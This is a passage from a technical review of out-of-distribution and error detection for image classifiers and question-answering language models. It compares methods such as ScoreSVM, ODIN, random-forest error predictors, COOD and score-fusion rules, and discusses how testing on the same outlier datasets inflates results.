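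Shafaei and colleagues show ScoreSVM's average accuracy under both tests as bars in a chart and don't print the values. Their written results do establish some of the order:

| Compared with ScoreSVM | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MC-Dropout | averages seven predictions made with random units switched off | ScoreSVM gave a stronger signal |
| DeepEnsemble | averages the predictions of five separately trained networks | ScoreSVM gave a stronger signal |
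| LogisticSVM | trains an SVM on the logits of a network trained with another loss | ScoreSVM was more accurate |
| ODIN | applies a cut-off to adjusted softmax outputs | ODIN was more accurate on larger pictures |

Learning from the logits thus worked better than two ways of estimating the network's uncertainty that need more computation. But ScoreSVM cannot have averaged above 78% on the larger pictures, where ODIN did better. The written results do not include a comparison between ScoreSVM and the plain probability threshold, so they do not show whether training on labelled outliers improved on using confidence alone.

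The tests did not include boosting. Comparing the number of adjustable parameters in each method, for a network with ten classes, gives a rough idea of where boosting would fall among the tested methods.

| Detector | What the training outliers help to set | Adjustable numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Probability threshold | the cut-off | 1 |
| ODIN | the cut-off, the temperature and the size of the nudge | 3 |
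| ScoreSVM, if linear | one weight per logit and an offset | 11 |
| Gradient boosting with default settings | split thresholds and leaf values | up to 1,500 |
| Image network trained directly | the whole of ResNet-50 | over 20 million |

Judging by the number of adjustable values, boosting should lose more than ScoreSVM on unseen outliers but less than the image network. This is only a guess, because that number is a crude measure of flexibility and the kind of input also matters. For example, a booster that receives ten probabilities cannot learn that outliers lack colour unless the lack of colour affects those probabilities.

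### Separating a bad cut-off from a bad ranking

In OD-test, even the plain probability threshold depends on the training outliers, because they are used to set the cut-off. Suppose every inlier has a confidence above 0.9 and every training outlier has one below 0.3. A cut-off of 0.6 separates them perfectly. If the unseen outliers all have confidences between 0.7 and 0.85, the detector accepts every one and its accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing. But the AUROC is 1, because every inlier has a higher confidence than every outlier. A fall in accuracy can therefore come from a bad cut-off, a bad ranking or both, and the 68% average does not show how much each contributed.

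AUROC does not depend on a choice of cut-off. *Supplementary Material to "Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Cosine Similarity"* (2020) reports AUROC under both kinds of test. The table shows the results for one CIFAR-10 network, with cropped pictures from Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class collection of small photographs, as the outliers.

| Detector | AUROC, same-dataset test | AUROC, held-out-dataset test |
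|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.949 | 0.949 |
| ODIN | 0.988 | 0.983 |
| Mahalanobis detector | 0.945 | 0.864 |

The maximum softmax probability has no settings to tune, so its ranking cannot change. ODIN lost very little. The Mahalanobis detector, which scores an input by how far its features lie from those of the known classes, lost 0.08, falling from level with the baseline to well below it. The comparison shows that tuning on one outlier dataset can inflate a ranking, although none of these detectors is a classifier trained on softmax vectors.

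The cropped pictures supplied with ODIN's code also had a black frame two pixels wide. With corrected crops, the held-out AUROC was 0.960 for ODIN and 0.933 for the baseline, so some of their apparent success probably came from responding to the frame. Crops from LSUN, another outlier collection supplied with the same code, had the frame too. A detector trained on one of these collections could recognise the other by its border, so a held-out-dataset test is convincing only if the datasets do not share artefacts from how they were prepared.

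### A different order on medical images

Cao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*, tested many of the same methods, including ScoreSVM, on chest X-rays, photographs of the retina and tissue slides. They used OD-test's code for the methods the two studies shared and kept the training and test outliers separate. They describe the best methods as "almost opposite" to those in the earlier study.

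A binary classifier had the best average accuracy in the tests by Cao and colleagues. This does not contradict the 68% reported by Shafaei and colleagues, because the two studies use the term differently. Shafaei and colleagues trained a whole network on the pictures, while Cao and colleagues trained a simple classifier on features from the frozen base network. The latter is therefore a kind of second-stage classifier, but it uses the features just before the last layer instead of the outputs. It did better on average than ScoreSVM, which used only the logits. This would be expected if the last layer discards useful information, though the two methods also fit their boundaries differently.

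Cao and colleagues trained detectors to reject irrelevant pictures, such as digits or hand X-rays given to a network for chest X-rays. They drew training outliers from three sources and tested on the remaining sources. They suspect that the variety of training outliers explains the binary classifier's success. In additional experiments, the differences between the four best methods shrank quickly as the number of outlier sources grew.

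For the chest X-ray networks, no method detected near outliers significantly more accurately than guessing. Cao and colleagues left four conditions, including enlarged hearts and collapsed lungs, out of the networks' training. They used one as training outliers for the detectors and the other three as test outliers. Examples of one unknown disease did not enable the detectors to recognise the others, even though all the images were ordinary chest X-rays.

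### Limits of the study and rules that lasted

OD-test's results are weak evidence about current networks. Shafaei and colleagues trained VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on each inlier dataset, using images at most 96 pixels wide. On the same accuracy scale, the 2021 boosted classifier reached 81% to 86% on unseen outliers, but it benefited from networks pretrained on ImageNet and was tested on different outlier datasets. The two results therefore can't show that boosting is better than ScoreSVM.

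Some of the test outliers may also have shown known classes. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 pictures from Tiny ImageNet because they overlapped with the CIFAR classes. OD-test's totals imply that it excluded at most one pair of datasets, so it must have paired at least one of the two CIFAR collections with Tiny ImageNet. Larger pictures had the same problem. *In or Out?*, the 2023 paper that introduced the NINCO outlier set, found known classes in more than half the pictures of some outlier sets then used for ImageNet.

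The principle of using separate test outliers has held up better than the study's numerical results. Shafaei and colleagues urged researchers to replace two-dataset tests with OD-test in the 2019 version of their study, *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, OpenOOD v1.5, requires training outliers and test outliers to come from different classes, and applies the same rule to the outliers used for tuning. It also tests each detector on several outlier datasets. The first version of OpenOOD allowed classes to overlap, which Zhang and colleagues say turned the task into "a trivial supervised classification problem".

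However, outliers from different classes can still come from the same dataset. For CIFAR networks, OpenOOD v1.5 tunes detectors on 20 Tiny ImageNet classes and uses other Tiny ImageNet classes as near outliers in the test. A detector could therefore benefit from learning how Tiny ImageNet pictures tend to look. OD-test is stricter because it keeps the entire dataset that supplies the test outliers out of training.

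OpenOOD v1.5 reports AUROC instead of accuracy at one cut-off, which avoids confusing a bad cut-off with a bad ranking. It also reports the share of inliers flagged by mistake when the cut-off catches 95% of the outliers. Unlike OD-test, however, it does not rotate the training outliers. Each inlier dataset has one fixed set, and the full ImageNet-1k benchmark has none. Diers and Pigorsch likewise used food images as the training outliers for every booster, so their experiment does not test whether cars, textures or house numbers would have worked better or worse.

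## Predicting a question-answering model's errors on unfamiliar text

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, varied the training outliers, using text instead of pictures. Their base network was BERT, a language model fine-tuned to answer a question by selecting a stretch of an accompanying passage. It gives each candidate answer a softmax probability. They froze this network and trained a random forest on seven numbers: the five largest softmax probabilities, the length of the passage and the length of the predicted answer. Unlike gradient boosting, a random forest grows its decision trees independently and averages their predictions.

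The forest also differs from the detectors described so far by predicting whether BERT's answer is wrong rather than whether the question is an outlier.

### Why errors and outliers differ

An image classifier is always wrong about an unknown class, but a question-answering model such as BERT may answer a question from an unfamiliar dataset correctly. Kamath and colleagues tested a BERT model on SQuAD, the collection of questions about Wikipedia passages it was trained on, and on five other datasets.

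| Dataset | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| SQuAD (familiar) | 81.0% |
| TriviaQA | 48.4% |
| HotpotQA | 44.9% |
| Natural Questions | 42.8% |
| NewsQA | 40.5% |
| SearchQA | 18.0% |

A system that refused every unfamiliar question would needlessly refuse nearly half of the TriviaQA questions. It would also answer the SQuAD questions, because they are inliers, and get about one in five wrong.

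### Coverage at a fixed accuracy

Selective prediction means deciding which inputs to answer and which to refuse. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers. Lowering the confidence threshold raises coverage but usually lowers accuracy on the answered questions, so Kamath and colleagues report the highest coverage possible at a required accuracy.

Suppose a test has five familiar and five unfamiliar questions, listed here from the most confident answer to the least.

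| Confidence | Source | Answer | Accuracy if the system stops here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | familiar | right | 100% |
| 0.93 | unfamiliar | right | 100% |
| 0.90 | familiar | right | 100% |
| 0.86 | unfamiliar | wrong | 75% |
| 0.81 | familiar | right | 80% |
| 0.74 | unfamiliar | wrong | 67% |
| 0.66 | familiar | right | 71% |
| 0.60 | unfamiliar | right | 75% |
| 0.52 | familiar | wrong | 67% |
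| 0.41 | unfamiliar | wrong | 60% |

The system can answer at most the first five of the ten questions with 80% accuracy, so its coverage at 80% accuracy is 50%. A perfect outlier detector would give the same coverage, because it would accept the five familiar questions, four of which the system answers correctly, and refuse the rest. A perfect error predictor would rank the six correct answers first. The system could then give one wrong answer and still be at least 80% accurate, for a coverage of 70%.

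The measure somewhat overstates how well the system would perform in deployment, because the threshold that gives exactly 80% accuracy is found using the test answers. A deployed system would have to set its threshold without those answers.

### Twenty pairs of outlier sources

The experiment covered all 20 ordered pairs of the five unfamiliar datasets, with the first in each pair supplying the training outliers and the second serving as the unseen outlier dataset. For each pair, the forest was trained on 1,600 outliers and 1,600 SQuAD questions that BERT had not been trained on. Another 400 of each were used to choose the forest's settings. The test set contained 4,000 new SQuAD questions and 4,000 questions from the unseen dataset. For comparison, Kamath and colleagues trained a forest on the same total number of examples, all from SQuAD.

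| Method | Training outliers | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | none | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| The same, with BERT retrained on SQuAD and outliers | yes | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Forest trained to predict errors | none | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Forest trained to predict errors | yes | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Forest trained to detect outliers | yes | 37.9% | 14.3% |
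| Best possible | – | 74.9% | 66.6% |

BERT answers 59.9% of the mixed questions correctly. A perfect error predictor could keep all of those answers and add wrong ones until they made up a fifth of the total, so the best possible figure is 59.9/0.8, or 74.9%.

Most of the forest's gain came from learning from BERT's mistakes on familiar questions rather than from outliers. At 80% accuracy, the forest trained on SQuAD alone gained 5.4 points over the maximum softmax probability, and adding outliers to the training data gained another 2.4. The proportions are similar at 90% accuracy.

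The outlier-detecting forest had the same features and training examples as the best error predictor, but its different target made it do worse than the maximum softmax probability. The accuracies in the first table imply that even a perfect outlier detector, which accepted all the SQuAD questions first and then unfamiliar ones at random, would reach a coverage of about 51%, below the error predictor's 56.1%.

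Even the best forest closed less than a third of the gap between the result from maximum softmax probability and the best possible result. Part of the remaining gap comes from the scoring. Kamath and colleagues examined 100 confident answers that had been marked wrong when NewsQA supplied the outliers for training and TriviaQA supplied those for testing. In 62 of them, BERT had given a valid alternative answer or chosen a slightly different stretch of text from the reference.

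A method without a forest did slightly better but needed much more computation. It averaged BERT's probabilities over 30 runs, each with a different random set of units switched off, and reached a coverage of 57.5% at 80% accuracy. A forest trained on those averages and their spread, with outliers in its training data, reached 60.0%.

### When the forest helps

Kamath and colleagues also varied the proportion of familiar questions in both the forest's training data and the test. The forest was clearly better than the maximum softmax probability when familiar and unfamiliar questions were mixed, but hardly better when the questions were all familiar or all unfamiliar.

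The reason is that the same confidence corresponds to different accuracy in the two groups. When BERT's confidence was 0.6, its answer was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but only 45% of the time on unfamiliar questions. A single confidence threshold has to be strict enough to exclude confident mistakes on unfamiliar questions, so it also excludes many right answers on SQuAD. The published breakdown implies that, at 80% accuracy, a threshold on the maximum softmax probability accepted roughly 59% of the SQuAD questions and 37% of the unfamiliar ones, while the forest accepted about 76% and 36%. Almost all the forest's extra answers were therefore to SQuAD questions.

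This limits the method's value in a service where unfamiliar questions are rare. It also means that the forest helped mainly by putting the two groups on a common scale, which is a smaller task than finding the mistakes within either group.

### Which features matter

Removing features from the forest and retraining it shows how much each contributes to coverage at 80% accuracy.

| Features removed | Coverage |
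|---|---|
| None | 56.1% |
| Answer length | 55.7% |
| Largest probability | 55.5% |
| Second to fifth largest probabilities | 54.3% |
| Passage length | 51.7% |
| All five probabilities | 24.6% |

The probabilities are indispensable as a group, but the largest one alone is not, presumably because the other four contain much of the same information. The most valuable single feature is passage length, which does not come from the softmax. Kamath and colleagues say it matters because longer passages contain more candidate answers and because passage length differs greatly between datasets. The second reason means that passage length partly serves to identify the dataset.

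Passage length may also explain how a forest trained only on SQuAD improved results on other datasets. If BERT makes more mistakes on long SQuAD passages, the forest will learn to predict more errors on long passages, including those in other datasets. Kamath and colleagues did not test this explanation by removing features from the SQuAD-only forest.

The 51.7% result without passage length is the most relevant to a detector that receives only softmax outputs. It is 3.5 points above the result for maximum softmax probability, a gain less than half that of the full forest. The forest without passage length still used answer length as an input.

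Adding the question's length or the number of words it shared with the passage as a further feature did not improve results on validation data. Kamath and colleagues suspect that such features can be misleading. A long question in SQuAD may have more words that match the passage, which makes it easier, while a long question in HotpotQA may join two questions.

### Which training outliers work best

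The error-predicting forest beat the maximum softmax probability in all 20 pairs, but the gain depended on how similar the two outlier datasets were. TriviaQA and SearchQA, which both use web snippets as passages, were especially useful training sources for each other. NewsQA, the only other dataset not based on Wikipedia, helped with both. No dataset helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

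Kamath and colleagues also trained the forest on outliers from the test dataset itself. They summarised results over all thresholds by the area under the curve of error rate against coverage, where lower is better. The average area was 20.5 for the maximum softmax probability, 18.5 for a forest trained on outliers from another dataset and 17.9 for one trained on outliers from the test dataset. More than three quarters of the improvement therefore carried over to unseen datasets. This is a good result for a learned detector, although much of the improvement did not depend on outliers.

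If labelled questions from the test dataset are available, they are better used to retrain BERT than to train a second-stage classifier. Retraining BERT and using its maximum softmax probability reduced the area to 16.4.

### What sorting the probabilities hides

The forest's inputs are BERT's five probabilities in descending order, without the answers they belong to. The probabilities cannot have a fixed order, as an image classifier's can, because the candidate answers change with every passage.

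Sorting still discards information about which answer each probability belongs to. Suppose BERT gives probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 to its two best answers. The forest receives the same two numbers whether the answers are "1912" and "in 1912", where the split is harmless, or "1912" and "1921", where there is a real risk of error.

The same problem affects detectors for models that write their answers. These models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and compute a new softmax vector for each. *Learning on LLM Output Signatures for Gray-Box Behavior Analysis* (Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues, 2025) introduces LOS-Net, a small neural network trained to predict errors from the largest probabilities at each step and the probability and rank of the chosen token. LOS-Net also sorts the probabilities, and its designers acknowledge that this discards the link between probabilities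 and words.

Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities*, restored that link with a detector called GURI, which attaches a fixed random code to each token. They tested GURI and LOS-Net with three language models and three question-answering datasets, giving both detectors the ten largest probabilities at each step. In same-dataset tests, the average AUROC (the chance that a right answer gets a higher score than a wrong one) was 0.721 for LOS-Net and 0.791 for GURI, so the sorted probabilities had left out useful information.

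### Error predictors for language models on unseen datasets

Goldshtein and colleagues also tested both detectors on datasets absent from training, so their study is a close modern counterpart to the 2020 experiment. The table gives the average AUROC. The confidence baseline is a simple statistic, such as the mean or minimum, of the chosen tokens' probabilities.

| Training and test datasets | Language model | Confidence | LOS-Net | GURI |
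|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA and TriviaQA | same | 0.623 | 0.696 | 0.733 |
| HotpotQA and TriviaQA | different | 0.623 | 0.572 | 0.621 |
| Natural Questions and either of the others | same | 0.591 | 0.530 | 0.529 |
| Natural Questions and either of the others | different | 0.591 | 0.516 | 0.510 |

The first row is good evidence that an error predictor trained on output probabilities can work on a new dataset. The baseline even had an advantage, because Goldshtein and colleagues used labelled examples from each test dataset to choose its best summary for that dataset. When tested on the dataset used in training, the same detectors averaged 0.771 for LOS-Net and 0.822 for GURI, so testing on that dataset inflated their scores by 0.075 and 0.089.

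Both detectors clearly failed in the third row, where they performed close to chance. The Natural Questions prompts included a passage containing relevant information, while the other two datasets supplied only the question, so the task changed as well as the dataset. The 2020 experiment did not test such a change because all its datasets supplied passages.

The labels add some uncertainty to these figures. An answer counted as right if the generated text contained the reference answer anywhere, even after the model had signalled the end of its reply.

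*How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?* (Jafar, Ghani and colleagues, 2026) found a similar limit using a different kind of input, the internal state of the language model Gemma-3 just before it began to answer. The study used SQuAD and four of the five unfamiliar datasets from the 2020 experiment. The average AUROC was 0.759 when the probes were trained and tested on the same dataset, and 0.709 over the 20 pairs of different datasets. Probes transferred best from TriviaQA to SearchQA (0.834) and worst from SQuAD to HotpotQA (0.526), much as the earlier results would suggest. Training on four datasets together raised the average on the held-out dataset to 0.763, as good as training on the test dataset. But the probes did no better than guessing when moved between these passage-based questions and open-ended medical ones.

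Output probabilities may be a safer input than internal states for unseen datasets. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 kinds of input under the same conditions. Internal states were among the best inputs in same-dataset tests, but performance dropped less on other datasets when the input was the ten largest output probabilities. More flexible classifiers generally did worse than linear ones on other datasets, so boosted trees call for caution.

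The choice of classifier matters less than the scores it receives. Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026), in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, trained random forests, boosted trees and simpler models to combine several uncertainty scores. The best combination beat the best single score in 23 of 28 tests on a related but unseen dataset. But many of those scores required generating ten extra answers and checking whether they agreed. Combinations of scores based only on token probabilities beat the best single score of that kind in just 11 of 20 settings, even when tested on the dataset they were trained on.

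One likely reason is that averages over an answer hide where the model was uncertain. In *HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026), boosted trees trained on such summaries scored 0.418 on macro-F1, which gives right and wrong answers equal weight, while a network that processed the probabilities in order scored 0.670. The test covered ten groups of tasks. Six were absent from training, but all ten were used in selecting the final models.

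A detector can also perform worse when the language model changes. When Shapiro and colleagues applied their detector for Llama 3.1 to the probabilities of Qwen 2.5, its macro-F1 fell from 0.670 to 0.540, not far above the 0.507 of random guessing.

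## Species recognition with nineteen scores and a random forest

A second-stage classifier for images can also take separate scores as input instead of the softmax vector. Hogeweg, Gangireddy and colleagues (2024) built one in *COOD* for networks that identify living things in photographs. They kept each base network frozen and trained a random forest on nineteen scores per picture, using labelled outliers and scikit-learn's default settings.

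The random forest takes nineteen scores as input, regardless of how many classes the network has. One of the networks distinguishes 8,142 species. The 2021 gradient-boosted classifier is limited to 700 splits, so it would leave more than nine tenths of the columns in a softmax vector of that length unused.

### Four kinds of score

The scores fall into four main families, which measure output confidence, distance to neighbours, reconstruction error and disagreement between two classifiers. The best single score on average was the maximum softmax probability at a temperature of 2. This confidence measure is ODIN's score without the change to the image.

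For the neighbour scores, the method finds the 30 training pictures whose features are most similar to those of the new picture. A large average distance $\bar d$ to them suggests an outlier. Gangireddy (2023), in *Knowing the Unknown*, proposed weighting such distances by how mixed the neighbours are:

$$\text{score} = \bar d\,(1+H), \qquad H = -\sum_c h_c \log_2 h_c$$

Here $h_c$ is the share of the neighbours that belong to species $c$. If all 30 belong to one species, $H$ is 0 and the distance stays the same. If they divide evenly between two species, $H$ is 1 and the score doubles.

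Reconstruction error measures how much of a picture's features lies outside the directions in which inliers usually vary. Principal component analysis finds those directions. The method projects the features onto them and measures the distance between the projection and the original. If inliers varied only along the horizontal axis, a picture with features (3, 4) would be reconstructed as (3, 0), an error of 4. Reconstruction error can recover some of the evidence that the last layer discards.

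The disagreement scores use the 30 neighbours as a second classifier, with the share of neighbours belonging to each species as its probability. One score averages these probabilities with the softmax vector and takes the largest entry. If both give "gull" 0.9 and "tern" 0.1, the score is 0.9. If the neighbours give the reverse, it is 0.5. Another score measures how far apart the two predicted species are in the biological classification. Two gull species in the genus *Larus* are at distance 1, while a bird and a plant are much further apart. Hogeweg and colleagues suggest that the two classifiers disagree more on outliers because the boundaries between classes are poorly defined where there is no training data.

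With these scores, the forest must be trained on validation inliers, because a picture from the base network's training set would be its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero. Computing the scores also requires the network's features and a searchable store of its training pictures, so COOD cannot work with a remote network that returns only probabilities.

### Results on three networks

One base network sorts photographs into eight broad groups, such as plants, fungi and vertebrates, with 93.7% accuracy. A second recognises 972 kinds of vertebrate found in Norway, with 86.3% accuracy. The third, a published network, recognises the 8,142 species in the iNaturalist 2018 collection, with 60.2% accuracy. The outliers were ImageNet pictures without organisms and, for the Norwegian network, two sets of unfamiliar species.

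The table gives the share of outliers caught when the threshold refuses 1% of the inliers that the network classified correctly. This is stricter than the usual limit of 5%.

| Base network | Outliers | Maximum softmax probability | COOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad groups | ImageNet without organisms | 19.3% | 85.8% |
| Broad groups | ImageNet cars | 12.1% | 97.0% |
| Norwegian vertebrates | ImageNet without organisms | 55.3% | 94.6% |
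| Norwegian vertebrates | Norwegian species other than vertebrates | 57.7% | 91.3% |
| Norwegian vertebrates | vertebrates not found in Norway | 28.7% | 65.7% |
| iNaturalist 2018 | ImageNet without organisms | 54.3% | 83.3% |

The vertebrates from outside Norway are the near outliers. COOD detected 151 of the 230 in the test and accepted the rest, about a third, while the baseline detected 66. This comparison somewhat overstates COOD's advantage, because the baseline uses the plain maximum softmax probability, and confidence at a temperature of 2 was a better single score.

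For iNaturalist 2018, the preprint's abstract and the supplement to *COOD* both give 85.4% instead of 83.3%. The difference probably arises because the forest's scores take few distinct values, and the 83.3% was measured at a cut-off that refused slightly under 1% of the correctly classified inliers.

The 1% leaves out misclassified inliers, which the forest refuses more often. The published counts imply that COOD refused 4.9% of all iNaturalist inliers. About nine in ten of the refused inliers would otherwise have received a wrong species name.

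### The same outlier sources in training and testing

Every outlier source in the table appears to have supplied pictures for both training and testing the forest. The test sets contain about a fifth of each source: 5,792 of 28,801 ImageNet pictures for the broad-group network, 199 of 1,000 pictures of cars, 5,617 of 28,629 pictures of Norwegian species other than vertebrates, and 230 of 1,123 pictures of vertebrates from elsewhere. This matches the 80/20 split that Hogeweg and colleagues describe.

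These are therefore same-dataset tests, so they do not show that COOD recognises outliers from a new source. ImageNet pictures may differ from field photographs in framing, camera or compression as well as in subject, and a forest trained on thousands of them could learn any of these differences that affect its input scores. The advantage of fitting on known outliers can almost disappear on a new source. On ImageNet networks, Lee and Kang found that a linear combination of two scores, fitted on four outlier datasets, beat an unfitted score by only 0.002 in AUROC on a fifth.

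This objection applies less to the unfamiliar species, because they too probably come from field photographs. Hogeweg and colleagues describe the near set as "1,123 images/novel classes", which may mean one picture per species. If so, none of the species in the test had appeared in training, and the 65.7% shows some ability to recognise new species from a familiar collection. Training a forest only on ImageNet outliers and testing it on the vertebrates from elsewhere would give a much clearer answer and need no new data.

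### Inliers that the network misclassifies

A blurred photograph of a known species is an inlier, but the network may label it wrongly, and its scores may look like those of an outlier. Hogeweg and colleagues compared three ways of labelling such pictures when training the forest:

- as inliers, like any other picture of a known species;
- as outliers, so that the forest separates correctly classified inliers from everything else;
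- as classes of their own.

With separate classes, the forest classifies each input as one of four types: correctly classified inliers, confident and serious mistakes on inliers, other mistakes on inliers, and outliers. A mistake is confident and serious if its softmax probability is above 0.8 and the predicted species is more than 4 away from the true one in the biological classification. The outlier score can be either one minus the probability of a correctly classified inlier or one minus the combined probability of all three inlier classes.

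The same choice arises when scoring the test, where misclassified inliers can be left out, counted as inliers or counted as outliers. The table shows the share of outliers caught on iNaturalist 2018 under each option when the threshold rejects 1% of the inliers as that option defines them.

| Misclassified inliers in training | Left out of the test | Counted as inliers | Counted as outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
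| labelled as inliers | 87.7% | 68.9% | 67.3% |
| labelled as outliers | 85.4% | 58.5% | 66.7% |
| own classes, one minus "correct" | 87.9% | 58.6% | 69.1% |
| own classes, one minus all inlier classes | 88.5% | 70.3% | 68.2% |

The network misclassified 1,980 of the 4,908 test inliers. If the test leaves these out, the threshold may refuse 29 of the 2,928 correctly classified ones. With the forest in the second row, that threshold also refuses about 212 misclassified inliers, which do not affect the score. If the test includes the misclassified inliers, the threshold may refuse only 49 of all 4,908 inliers, so it has to be much stricter. The share of outliers caught then falls from 85.4% to 58.5%.

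Counting the mistakes as outliers lowers the score for a different reason. The threshold stays where it was when they were left out, because it still depends only on the correctly classified inliers. The detector makes exactly the same decisions, but the share caught now includes mistakes, which it seldom catches. In the last row, it catches 88.5% of the 5,738 real outliers and 8.8% of the 1,980 mistakes:

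$$\frac{0.885 \times 5{,}738 + 0.088 \times 1{,}980}{5{,}738 + 1{,}980} = 0.681$$

This agrees with the published 68.2% apart from rounding and small differences in the threshold.

Scoring therefore affects the result far more than training does here. With misclassified pictures left out of the test, the choice of training changes the result by about three points, while changing the scoring can shift a single forest's result by 29. Two detectors are comparable only if their tests treat misclassified pictures the same way. In 2021, Diers and Pigorsch counted every refused inlier as an error, including those from a car network that misclassified 34% of its test pictures.

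The training choice has a larger effect on how many mistakes the forest refuses. On the broad-group network, when mistakes were labelled as inliers, the forest refused 7.6% of them and 87.4% of the outliers. Giving mistakes their own classes, with one minus "correct" as the score, raised the share of mistakes refused to 26.6% and lowered the share of outliers refused only to 87.0%. Hogeweg and colleagues prefer this version, which makes sense for an identification app because refusing a mistake spares the user a wrong name. A biologist searching for new species might choose differently, because each refused picture of a known species is a false lead.

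Separate classes can serve both users, because the forest also predicts why it refused a picture. When it predicts a misclassified inlier, an app could ask for a sharper photograph, and a biologist could ignore the picture. On the broad-group network, ignoring these pictures reduces the biologist's false leads from 26.6% of all mistakes to 7.3%. On iNaturalist 2018, it reduces them only from 12.7% to 8.9%, so the forest is much worse there at telling mistakes from outliers.

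### Combining scores without a supervised model

Hogeweg and colleagues did not test combining their nineteen scores without labelled outliers, so we don't know how much the labels contributed. Several other methods combine scores using only inliers, and they differ in how unusual an input must be on each score to be flagged.

One rule in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods* (Novello, Prudent and colleagues, 2024) computes the share of inliers whose scores are all no more unusual than the input's. If the scores are independent, this share is the product of the input's percentiles on each score. A simpler rule standardizes each score using its mean and standard deviation over inliers, then adds the results. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses a third rule, which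 takes only the score on which the input looks most unusual.

The table compares the rules for two independent, normally distributed scores. Each rule is set to refuse 5% of inliers. A higher percentile means a more unusual input.

| Percentiles on the two scores | Product of percentiles | Sum | Strongest alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9 and 50 | accepts | refuses | refuses |
| 95 and 95 | refuses | refuses | accepts |
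| 85 and 85 | refuses | accepts | accepts |

The product suits outliers that are moderately unusual in every respect, and the strongest alarm suits those that are extreme in one. The sum is a compromise between the two, and it did best when *CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) tested ways of combining a logit score with a feature score. Averaged over five networks, the AUROC was 0.849 for the sum, 0.838 for a rule close to the strongest alarm and 0.827 for a rule that required both scores to be unusual.

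Novello and colleagues used outliers to choose which of 28 scores to combine, but fitted the combination itself to inliers only. In their main experiment, the outliers came from the test datasets but were different pictures from those used for testing. In another, they used outliers from other datasets to make a shortlist, then outliers from the test datasets to make the final choice. The table gives AUROCs for one of their rules, which models the joint distribution of the scores with a formula called a copula.

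| Inliers and outliers | Best single score | Chosen on the test datasets | Shortlisted on other outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 0.907 | 0.907 | 0.912 |
| CIFAR-10, far | 0.933 | 0.967 | 0.967 |
| CIFAR-100, near | 0.804 | 0.818 | 0.823 |
| CIFAR-100, far | 0.866 | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| ImageNet-200, near | 0.838 | 0.882 | 0.866 |
| ImageNet-200, far | 0.930 | 0.951 | 0.926 |

The average gain over the best single score was 0.022 in the main experiment and 0.017 with the shortlist. Most of the benefit therefore remained when the method depended less on the test datasets, although both versions still depended on them to some extent. Using more than four scores did not improve results and sometimes made them worse. A rule fitted only to inliers cannot learn which scores are useless for detecting outliers, whereas COOD's forest can give those scores little influence.

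Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues (2024), in *COMBOOD*, combine just two scores and train on no outliers. One is the distance $d_{\text{NN}}$ to a near neighbour among the training pictures. The other is the Mahalanobis distance $d_{\text{M}}$, which measures how unusual the largest and smallest values entering each activation layer of the network are. Apart from a constant, their familiarity score is

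$$S = -\sqrt{n}\,\log d_{\text{NN}} - \tfrac{1}{2}d_{\text{M}}^2$$

where $n$ is the number of features. On CIFAR-10, it raised the AUROC of the neighbour distance alone from 0.906 to 0.911 for near outliers and from 0.930 to 0.946 for far ones. On CIFAR-100, it lowered the near result from 0.802 to 0.788 and raised the far result from 0.824 to 0.859. Almost all of that rise came from house numbers, since the gains and losses on the other three far datasets nearly cancelled. Outliers also had a small influence on the method, because Rajasekaran and colleagues chose one constant after comparing detection results on test data.

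Yang, Kim and Bahk tested COMBOOD on other networks. It had the best average AUROC of 17 methods on both of their CIFAR-100 networks, but reached only 0.712 on a transformer trained on ImageNet. Much of that failure came from giving the method only about 1% of the training pictures as inliers. With all of them, it reached 0.837. A method that avoids labelled outliers can therefore need more inliers.

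*Don't Replace, Complement* (Shin and Kim, 2026) reports the most consistent gains on near outliers. Its method standardises an existing detector's score and a second score on correctly classified inliers, then adds the second to the first at half weight. The second score measures how unusual a picture's features are for its predicted class, in the 16 directions most active for that class. Near-outlier AUROC rose in all 126 combinations of 18 detectors and seven ImageNet networks. On one transformer, it rose from 0.735 to 0.781 for the maximum softmax probability and from 0.799 to 0.811 for a much stronger detector, whose far-outlier AUROC fell from 0.933 to 0.923.

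## Learning to recognise a dataset instead of novelty

Testing a detector on outliers from the same dataset as its training outliers cannot show whether it has learned what unfamiliar inputs have in common or only what those training outliers look like. In October 2026, Lee and Kang distinguished between these possibilities by fitting increasingly flexible detectors to 11 ImageNet networks and six CIFAR-100 architectures.

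### How inflation is measured

Lee and Kang used five outlier datasets for ImageNet and six for CIFAR-100. They cut the evaluation inliers into halves $A$ and $B$, and each outlier dataset $t$ into halves $t_a$ and $t_b$. They then fitted every detector twice for each dataset and tested both versions on the same pictures:

$$w(t) = \text{AUROC on } B \text{ and } t_b \text{, after fitting on } A \text{ and } t_a$$

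$$h(t) = \text{AUROC on } B \text{ and } t_b \text{, after fitting on } A \text{ and } u_a \text{ for every other dataset } u$$

Inflation is the average difference over the set $T$ of outlier datasets:

$$I = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\big(w(t) - h(t)\big)$$

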